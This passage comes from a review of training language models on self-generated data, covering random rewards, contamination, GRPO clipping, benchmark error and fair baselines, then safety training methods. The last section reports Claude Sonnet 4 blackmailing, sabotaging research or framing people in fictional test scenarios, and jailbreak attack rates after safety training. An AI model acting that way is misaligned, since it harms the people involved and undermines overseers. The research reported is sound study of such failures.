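The audit shows that Qwen had trained on many of the questions, but not that random rewards work by bringing them back. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated RandomCalculation, a set of new arithmetic expressions that take up to 20 steps to evaluate. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be positive. For a model's answer $a$ and the true value $b$, the reward was instead

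$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true value is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns about 0.80 and an answer of 120 earns 0.40.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, its gains were small and unstable on five-step problems and mostly disappeared on ten-step problems. Rewarding the worst answers quickly ruined its performance.

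Results on AIME fit the audit, although AIME has too few questions for precise comparisons. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 all rewards not based on correct answers changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect inside the model. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards made the MATH-500 answers more predictable to the model, but made the full text of question and answer less predictable. In Llama, both became less predictable. The researchers then copied internal activations from the trained model into the original, one layer at a time. Copying the activations from layers 18 to 20 restored much of the trained model's accuracy, and scaling particular neurons in the identified layers raised or lowered performance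 on contaminated questions.

This is good evidence of where the change takes effect, but weaker evidence that the change is recall. Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, and some of those answers could have improved for another reason. Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this gain to better formatting and to ability the model already had.

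They found the same signs of contamination in Qwen3-8B, which many of the experiments above used, so its gains on older benchmarks such as MATH-500 need the same caution.

### Clipping in GRPO

Random rewards push each answer's probability up as often as down, so their effects should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping prevents this. With the usual setting of 0.2, GRPO stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times its old value and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. Beyond either limit, the token receives only updates that push its probability back toward the old value.

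These corrections favor tokens that are already likely. A token with an old probability of 0.85 can't cross the upper limit, because its probability would have to reach 1.02. It can cross only the lower limit, where the correction raises its probability. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become likelier, and so do the habits and memorized answers they make up.

The experimental evidence conflicts. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, and none reproduced the gain within 650 steps, although runs without clipping varied greatly and some happened to improve. By contrast, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that their model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it.

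Chen and colleagues also report that clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. That ratio doesn't rule out clipping as the explanation, because the unclipped part points in random directions, while clipping pushes in the same direction each time. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against it.

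Their explanation is that random rewards harm strong models less. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. With correct rewards, the rewards for those answers exceed the group average by a total of $n_c(1 - n_c/G)$. With random rewards, that total averages zero, so the expected loss is the full amount. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. This fits the smoother training curves of accurate models, but it doesn't explain why they improve, since the average signal under random rewards is zero in both cases.

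Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen family. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 before training became unstable. But they note that its base model and its teacher both show contamination on that benchmark, so the result doesn't rule out memorization.

### Skills that the model doesn't always use

Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model predicted the code's output without running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the score to about 59%.

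Shao and colleagues produced a similar effect without training by making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B also does worse with code, and nearly all of its gain came from questions where it stopped using code.

Code isn't the whole explanation for Qwen2.5-Math either. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward no longer helped, but the incorrect-answer reward raised MATH-500 scores as much as before.

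Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide the best evidence that random rewards can bring out a skill that doesn't depend on leaked answers. They used newly generated school arithmetic problems and checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, which are copies saved at different points in its training. One came from the end of general pretraining, and the other had trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more selective, task-focused text. Each checkpoint wrote a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, 16 times per combination:

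| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

With identical answers and rewards, the later checkpoint always gained more, so the difference must depend partly on the model being trained. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' account, which would require the quality of the sampled answers to explain the whole difference.

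Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the accuracy of one run of a later checkpoint rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Accuracy never rose above 23% when the whole prompt was random. The instruction contains no mathematics to learn from, so it probably triggered a way of answering that the model had already learned.

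They call what a model can attain through further training its reachability. For a starting model $\theta_0$, a training budget $B$ and a set $\mathcal{A}$ of permitted training procedures, it is

$$\text{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{E}\big[J(A_B(\theta_0))\big]$$

where $J$ is performance on the task, and the average covers the randomness of training. Reachability can differ widely between models with the same score. Two checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

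Random rewards are an unreliable way to use this potential. For the checkpoint 5 billion tokens into the second stage, the average gain was 26.8 points over eight runs, but only four runs reached high accuracy. Across twelve checkpoints from that stage, the average gain ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. A developer would also need correct answers to tell which runs had improved. Although the problems were new, the later checkpoint may have been trained on many similar ones.

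The differences between model families also seem to come largely from their earlier training. Rahman and colleagues gave a small Llama model more mathematical pretraining, then SFT on written-out reasoning. It could then learn from very few problems, from noisy labels and from its own votes, none of which had worked before. SFT on final solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that the dispute is still open, partly because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible. Qwen's gain on MATH-500 probably comes from a combination of better fit to the template, memorized answers and more frequent use of code. OLMo's gain on new problems shows that recall is not always necessary.

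### Whether reinforcement learning sharpens existing ability

Correct rewards raise a similar question, because a model might already be able to solve a problem but rarely do so. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k with large $k$. If training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should still outperform its base model when both get hundreds of attempts.

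The trained models scored higher than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models usually overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The model became more reliable on some problems and stopped solving others, as can also happen with majority voting.

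Yue and colleagues also found that the base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. The base model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions too, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every $k$.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results. Someone who guesses an AIME answer at random 256 times has a 23% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of 25 hard GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 had at least one solution with valid reasoning, and so did five of six AIME 2024 problems. Programming benchmarks, where guesses rarely pass the tests, showed the same crossover.

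Later results also often suggest that training makes existing ability easier to use. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report by practitioners, describes a gain of about two points on the first attempt and a loss of about three at 64 attempts. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) find in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that reinforcement learning succeeds only if the base model is already likely enough to produce the desired behaviour. If the model's success rate is 1 in 1,000, less than 1% of groups of eight answers contain a correct one, and GRPO gets no signal from groups without one.

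### Problems outside the base model's reach

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an expansion of capability as solving at least one problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. This definition is hard to apply because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write almost any solution. A more practical test is whether the base model can find a solution within a realistic number of attempts.

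By that standard, some studies do find new ability. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses artificial problems with a 256-token limit, which is too short for the ordinary solutions at the harder levels. On the hardest problems, the base model almost never succeeded even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it reliably solved them within 16. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers improved performance faster at first, especially on easier problems. The study shows that reinforcement learning can produce new strategies, though in a much simpler setting than ordinary mathematics.

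*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports similar results for real mathematics problems. A noticeable share of the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. Other problems became unsolvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains as training continued. Chance can explain some of these changes. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so a second set of attempts would often succeed without any training. But chance can't explain why some training variants also had a higher overall pass@256 than the base model on difficult benchmarks.

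A little outside help can extend a model's reach more dependably. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning changed pass@256 by −0.5 points on average across five models. They then tried a method with three steps:

1. Sample 256 answers to each training problem to find those that the model rarely or never solves.
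2. Fine-tune the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems that includes the hard ones but leaves enough that the model can sometimes solve.

After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above the base models'. The teacher supplied only a few dozen solutions, but these gave the models successes that GRPO could reinforce. This agrees with *Phantom Gains*, in which a stronger model's solutions helped with far more of the hardest problems than self-training did.

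The difference between sharpening and new ability may not matter much to most users. A person who asks for one answer benefits if a model's success rate rises from 2% to 90%, even if the base model could have found the answer in 256 attempts. The difference matters more for claims that a model can keep improving on its own data. If each round of training only makes existing solutions more common, progress stops once the model finds them reliably.

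### Controls that separate the explanations

Training with random or empty signals shows how much of a gain depends on the signal's content, and researchers can run this test with any method. Random rankings made SAO's model much worse, so the model's own rankings did contain useful information. In contrast, OPSD's teacher often worked just as well when given the solution to an unrelated problem. Because some random runs improve by luck, researchers should report the average of several runs instead of the best one.

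Gains on problems written after the base model's release can't come from recalling exact test questions, but they may come from a better fit to the template or more frequent use of an existing skill, since OLMo improved on new problems even when trained with random rewards. Comparing correct and random rewards on the same new problems is therefore more informative than using new problems or random rewards alone.

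Testing a method on a second model family can show whether a gain depends on behavior specific to the first. Shao and colleagues recommend this because so much research on reinforcement learning uses Qwen. But if the second model doesn't improve, that doesn't prove the first gain was spurious. On RandomCalculation, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never surpassed the best of its 16 attempts before training, even when trained with correct rewards, so it may have lacked the skills to benefit.

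Pass@k at large $k$ helps distinguish new ability from greater reliability, but it takes a lot of computation. With 256 attempts per problem, MATH-500 requires 128,000 answers from each model. The sampling settings also matter, because a trained model's answers are often less varied. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, and it still fell behind the base model.

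Simple self-distillation raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 on LiveCodeBench by 12.9 points and its pass@5 by 18.1. One would not expect sharpening alone to produce a larger gain at five attempts than at one, but five attempts are too few to show whether the original model could already solve the additional problems.

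## Random error, baselines and fair comparisons

The explanations in the previous section apply only if the gain is real. Scores also change by chance, because a model's answers are random and a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Many published gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, and others depend on a comparison that favours the new method.

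### The standard error of a score

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, and each answer scores 1 or 0. The variance of one answer's score is $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent answers divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of the time, a model's benchmark score lies within 1.96 standard errors of its true accuracy. For a score of 50% on AIME's 30 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/30}$, or 9.1 points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%. For a score of 80% on HumanEval's 164 problems, the standard error is 3.1 points and the range is 74% to 86%.

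Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies this by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger set, since researchers care about the skill rather than those particular questions. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. MGSM breaks that assumption because it contains 250 school problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. When Miller allowed for this dependence, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

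### Asking both models the same questions

If two models answer different questions, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. For two models near 50% on AIME, that is 12.9 points. If they answer the same questions, part of the error cancels, because a question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other.

Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 questions before training and 60 after. If the two tests use different questions, the standard error of the difference is 7.0 points, so the gain is only 1.4 standard errors. If they use the same questions, a researcher can count how many answers changed. If 15 went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, the variance of the change per question is $0.20 - 0.10^2 = 0.19$. The standard error is then 4.4 points and the gain is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

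Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For a model at 50% on HumanEval, the smallest statistically significant difference at the 5% level is about 11 points without pairing and 8 with it. SelfCodeAlign's 21-point gain on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems, is well above both thresholds, but the 1.3-point advantage of StarCoder2-3B's own examples over Llama-3-8B's is below them.

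### What repeated sampling removes

Many papers have the model answer each question several times and report the average. This reduces the error from random answers but not the error from the choice of questions. Miller works out a case in which the model's chance of success on a question is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With $K$ answers per question, the variance is then $1/12 + 1/(6K)$, where the first term comes from the choice of questions and the second from the random answers. Compared with the variance with one answer, two answers remove a third, four remove half, and no number removes more than two thirds. On AIME, the standard error would fall from 9.1 points to 5.3 at best.

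Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem. In a version of this example with true-or-false questions, the model would then get each question either always right or always wrong, which would triple the variance from the choice of questions.

Averaging over repeated runs works better in a paired comparison, because Wang found that randomness in a model's answers usually causes more of the error in a paired difference than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, pairing and averaging together reduce the smallest detectable difference to between 2 and 4 points. But reporting only the spread across runs leaves out the error from the choice of questions, since every run uses the same ones.

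### Training seeds

These calculations apply to one trained model. A claim about a training method must also account for variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the data and the starting values of the new weights. The three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the same 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than any of the differences between datasets and training schedules that they had spent weeks interpreting.

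To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ nine times in ten, when scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, each method needs about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, that is 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for one of 3.2. The value of $\sigma$ is itself rough, since it comes from three runs, one of which went badly.

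Results vary less between runs in other kinds of training. A self-training method in *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points over three seeds, and three reinforcement learning runs in *MLToolBench* (2026) scored 46.8%, 48.0% and 48.8%. Researchers therefore have to measure the variation for their own method. According to *What Broke & Why*, a single run can be enough to show that training is faster, but not that accuracy has risen by 2 points.

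### Published gains on a second test

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested published mathematics models under the same conditions. They first ran nine models 20 times each, and scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between runs. Moving a model to different hardware changed its score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small benchmarks, because averages over fewer runs were still unstable.

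For the main comparison, they used one evaluation program and one type of graphics processor, and gave each model a suitable prompt template, sampling settings and answer length. They ran the small competitions ten times and the larger benchmarks three times. These are some of the averages, in percent:

| Trained model | Starting model | AIME 2024: before | After | AIME 2025: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
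| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.9 | 22.3 | 21.3 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | 36.3 | 22.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | 37.0 | 22.3 | 30.3 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 30.7 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 28.0 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 | 30.5 | 7.3 | 26.0 |

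All the models except OpenThinker were trained with reinforcement learning. The Open-RS models showed no significant improvement in the retest, although their developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR's gain held up on the problems from both years. LIMR and Oat-Zero improved only on the 2024 problems, some of which Qwen2.5-Math could reproduce from memory before this training.

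Oat-Zero also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%, but the instruction-tuned version that Qwen's developers had released scored 82.9%. The method looks very effective compared with the base model, but unnecessary given that users could already download a higher-scoring model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues may have been too strict with some models. They call STILL-3's gain insignificant, and their main chart compares gains with the spread of single runs. That comparison suits a paper that reports one run, but an average of ten runs is more precise. STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors, counting only the error from randomness in the model's answers. The model was probably better on those 30 questions, although its gain on the 2025 questions was under two points.

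OpenThinker's large gains came from SFT on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. They are evidence for learning from stronger models, but provide little evidence about self-generated data.

### Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set

A model's score rises and falls during training, and a paper that reports the highest point counts some of the luck as improvement. Zhao and colleagues tested OPSD every 25 steps and reported both the final score and the peak. On AIME 2025, their 1.7B model started at 36.7%, peaked at 43.9% after 50 steps and ended at 41.1%, so the gain was 7.2 points at the peak and 4.4 at the end. These are the scores for Qwen3-4B:

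| Benchmark | Untrained | Step 25 | Step 50 | Step 75 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 72.5 | 74.4 | 73.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.4 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 66.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 46.1 | 43.9 |
| Average | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 62.8 | 61.4 |

The reported peak average for this model, 63.6%, combines the best scores of three different checkpoints. The best single checkpoint averaged 62.8%, and the last one averaged 0.2 points more than the untrained model.

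Luck alone could produce peaks of this size. Each score is an average over 12 answers per question, so if difficulty varies as much as in Miller's example, scores on one year's AIME would vary by about 2 points between equally good checkpoints. The best of four such scores would then be about 2 points too high on average. GRPO's scores in the same comparison are also peaks, so comparing them with OPSD's final scores would be unfair.

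Choosing the checkpoint on questions outside the test set avoids inflating the test score. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) used 492 development questions to choose the checkpoint, then reported its score on the test set. The chosen checkpoint of the paper's own method scored 52.2% on the development questions and 52.6% on the test set, so there was no sign of inflation. *MLToolBench* avoided the choice by scoring the last checkpoint of every run.

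### Weak baselines

A new method usually gets more tuning than the method it competes with. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), which compares GRPO with distillation from a stronger teacher, shows how much this can matter. Depending on the learning rate, GRPO's best score ranged from 8.6% to 18.9%, and distillation's from 14.1% to 18.4%. A researcher who tuned only distillation could report a lead of almost 10 points. When both were tuned, GRPO scored half a point higher and used just over half as much computation.

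OPSD was compared with two weak baselines, SFT and GRPO. SFT lowered the 8B model's average by 2 points, so OPSD's five-point lead over SFT is a gain of only about three points over the original model. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to the concise solutions in the training data, which taught the model to reason more briefly. GRPO was trained on unsuitable problems. Within 100 steps, more than half of its batches contained no differences in reward, and GRPO can't learn from such batches. A developer planning to use GRPO would have picked problems that the model solved only some of the time.

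OPSD has since been the baseline in such a comparison. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026), which proposes a rival method, gave the OPSD teacher only the final answer, whereas the original teacher received a full worked solution.

A prompt can also make a baseline score too low, as the chat template did for Qwen2.5-Math. A limit on answer length has a similar effect. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that a score under such a limit depends on both how often the model finishes within the limit and how often its finished answers are correct. If a model finishes 80% of its answers and gets 60% of those right, it scores 48%. If it learns to finish 90% with the same accuracy on finished answers, it scores 54%.

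*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) fairly compares GRPO with SFT on the model's own filtered answers, tuning SFT and using the same prompts for both. GRPO led by 10.9 points, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.1, and by 7.7 points when SFT also ran for several rounds. The lead was about as large when GRPO sampled no more answers than SFT did. On problems unlike the training data, GRPO led by 3.0 points, with an interval from −2.5 to 8.5, so it's unclear which method generalizes better.

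### Unequal compute and early stopping

Two methods that train for the same number of steps can take very different amounts of time. In *Localizing Credit at the Divergence*, a training step on Qwen3-8B took 20.6 seconds with OPSD and 11.2 with GRPO. Both spent 8.9 seconds sampling and scoring eight answers per problem, but OPSD's update took 11.7 seconds and GRPO's took 2.3. At that rate, the experiment's 1,500 steps would take 8.6 hours with OPSD and 4.7 with GRPO. OPSD finished 2.8 points ahead on AIME 2025, but GRPO could have run about 2,760 steps in 8.6 hours.

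Robert and Qader cite these times as evidence that OPSD saves generated tokens but not computation. That is true only if both methods sample the same answers. In the original experiments, OPSD probably used much less computation than GRPO, because it generated far less text per problem and ran for 100 steps instead of 500. The fairest way to compare the methods is to plot each one's score against hours on the same hardware.

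Such a plot should also continue until both methods have stopped improving, because a slower method can overtake a faster one, as GRPO did with SDPO. A developer with a small budget may still prefer the faster method, but a paper shouldn't present an early lead as a better final result.

### Reporting only the benchmarks that improved

OpenThinker2 scored 53.0% on AIME 2024 and 41.0% on AIME 2025, up from 30.5% and 26.0% for its predecessor, OpenThinker. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that it did worse than OpenThinker on three benchmarks left out of its developers' announcement, which showed only improvements. Scores fell from 88.3% to 81.6% on MATH-500, from 55.6% to 46.9% on OlympiadBench, and from 37.9% to 33.9% on Minerva.

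Selecting which benchmarks to report can also make a useless method look effective. Such a method has a 2.5% chance of a significant gain on any one benchmark, and a 14% chance of at least one on six independent benchmarks. Researchers should therefore name their benchmarks before training and report results on all of them.

### Reading "+3 points on AIME, one run"

Suppose a paper reports that a self-training method adds 3 points on AIME, based on one run with one answer per question. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so the model solved one more question, perhaps 16 instead of 15. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −15 to +21. Comparing the results question by question wouldn't support the claim either, because even if the model kept all 15 correct answers and added one, a single change would be an improvement half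 the time by chance.

If the researchers sample 64 answers per question from both models and the gain is still 3 points, random variation in the answers contributes a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the trained model is probably better on these 30 questions. But a single question that went from never solved to always solved would produce the whole gain, and that would be little evidence that the model is better at other math problems. Small improvements on 20 questions would be stronger evidence.

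The evidence still concerns one trained model. If scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs per method would usually detect a 3-point effect. With the standard deviation of 4.4 points that Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured, detecting the same effect would take 46 runs per method. Readers also need to know whether the researchers chose the checkpoint on AIME, how they tuned the baseline, how much computation each method used and which other benchmarks they tried.

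We can conclude from the original claim alone that the method didn't ruin the model and probably didn't add more than 20 points. The test was too small to detect a modest gain, so the result isn't evidence that the method fails. Detecting a 3-point gain 90% of the time, with one answer per question, would take about 2,900 questions, which is nearly 100 years' worth of AIME papers.

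## Safe behaviour and what the scores leave out

Even a benchmark gain that appears in repeated runs and against fair baselines shows only that a model solves more problems of a particular kind. Developers also use self-generated data to train models to behave safely, for instance to refuse dangerous requests but not harmless ones. The training loop is similar, but people supply written rules instead of reference answers or tests.

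### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic's models to avoid harmful answers without human labels for harm. They started with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it often complied with dangerous requests.

1. Give this model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, and sample a draft.
2. Have it criticize the draft according to one of 16 written principles, picked at random.
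3. Have it rewrite the draft in light of the criticism. Run steps 2 and 3 four times.
4. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
5. Sample two answers to each prompt from the fine-tuned model, and have a language model choose the less harmful one according to a random principle.
6. Train a preference model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then use it as the reward in reinforcement learning.

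In one example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The draft recommends an app, and the revision explains that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy.

Besides supplying the principles, people wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts and made all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness. The model made the 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness.

Crowdworkers talked to two models at a time and chose the better reply, in 8,135 comparisons for harmlessness and 10,274 for helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, the new models were less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. Some of that advantage may come from a change in the instructions. The crowdworkers in this test were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had rewarded evasion.

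The largest model's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and skipping the criticism step made no noticeable difference to large models' revisions. Models trained with too much reinforcement learning also used stock phrases, for example telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI uses its principles to produce answers and labels but doesn't train the model on the text of the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) teaches a reasoning model the text of a safety policy. OpenAI first trains the model to be helpful, without safety data, then puts the relevant part of the policy in the prompt and has the model reason about it before answering. A reward model, also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompts, fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, and continues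 with reinforcement learning.

The policy is privileged information, like the worked solution in self-distillation, but here the model given the policy writes the training text instead of scoring a student's text.

OpenAI compared its o1 model with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on two tests. StrongREJECT contains jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and XSTest contains harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. None of the other models outperformed o1 on both tests. But o1 also reasoned at length and the others didn't, so the comparison can't show how much the policy training contributed.

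### SpecAlign

Companies change their policies often and have different ones for different products. *Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates preference pairs directly from a policy document. It samples 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's published specification to make a short policy. One model then writes requests meant to make a second model break the policy. If the second model does, its answer becomes the rejected half of a pair. The model in training answers the same request with the policy in its prompt, and that answer becomes the preferred half.

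They did this for ten policies, with 277 to 720 pairs each, and trained three models on each policy using a mixture of SFT and DPO. Compliance with the policy, as scored by an LLM judge, rose in all 30 cases. These are averages over the ten policies, in percent:

| Model | Rule compliance: before | After | Unsafe answers: before | After | Score on harmless requests: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
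| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73 | 80 | 59 | 52 | 61 | 80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89 | 93 | 51 | 43 | 64 | 81 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 83 | 92 | 49 | 44 | 39 | 59 |

The last two columns come from FalseReject, which tests whether a model still helps with harmless requests. These scores make it unlikely that the models became more compliant simply by refusing more.

The fall in unsafe answers is less certain. Most of the safety scores are multiples of 1/59, which suggests that the tests had only 59 prompts. If so, a score near 50% has a standard error of 6.5 points, about as large as the improvement. The IFEval results also look odd, so they are weak evidence that SpecAlign preserves general ability. Untrained Llama scored 11.9%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size, scores above 70% in other studies.

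### Demonstrations with reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on examples of good behaviour is enough to make it behave well. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases. They then generated about 10,000 examples of similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, and fine-tuned the model on them. The rate fell only to 15%.

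They then added prompt instructions that led the model to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation, and removed those instructions before training. The best version lowered the rate to about 3%. Both sets of examples showed acceptable actions, so the difference came from the explanations.

A dataset of advice worked even better. In these conversations the user faces the ethical problem and Claude advises them, so the examples look quite unlike the test. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like situations. In the final step of producing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written constitution. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, roughly 19 times as high.

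Training on situations similar to the test lowered the rate of misbehaviour in the test but not in separate automated audits. Semantic duplicates caused the same problem in a coding benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

It is unclear how long the effects of such training last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about the constitution persisted through reinforcement learning. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on this kind of training as mixed.

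### A model's own answers or a stronger model's

One might expect a stronger model to provide better examples of safe behaviour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found the opposite for preference training. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on answers to the same 10,000 safety prompts, and varied where the answers came from. They then tried 100 jailbreak prompts on each model and had GPT-4o judge the replies. The last column is the average share of attacks that succeeded:

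| Preferred answer from | Rejected answer from | How the pair was labelled | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model itself | By a reward model | 14.3 |
| A pool of 11 models | The same pool | By a reward model | 22.2 |
| The original dataset | The original dataset | By people | 25.7 |
| A pool of 6 similar models | The same pool | By a reward model | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | The model itself | By source | 53.8 |
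| Larger open models | The model itself | By source | 54.8 |
| The dataset's preferred answers | The model itself | By source | 56.5 |

The gap of about 40 points between the top and bottom rows comes from differences in both who wrote the answers and how they were labelled. A reward model labelled the pairs in both of the first two rows, so comparing them gives a cleaner estimate of the benefit of using a model's own text. That benefit averaged 8 points and appeared in all six models.

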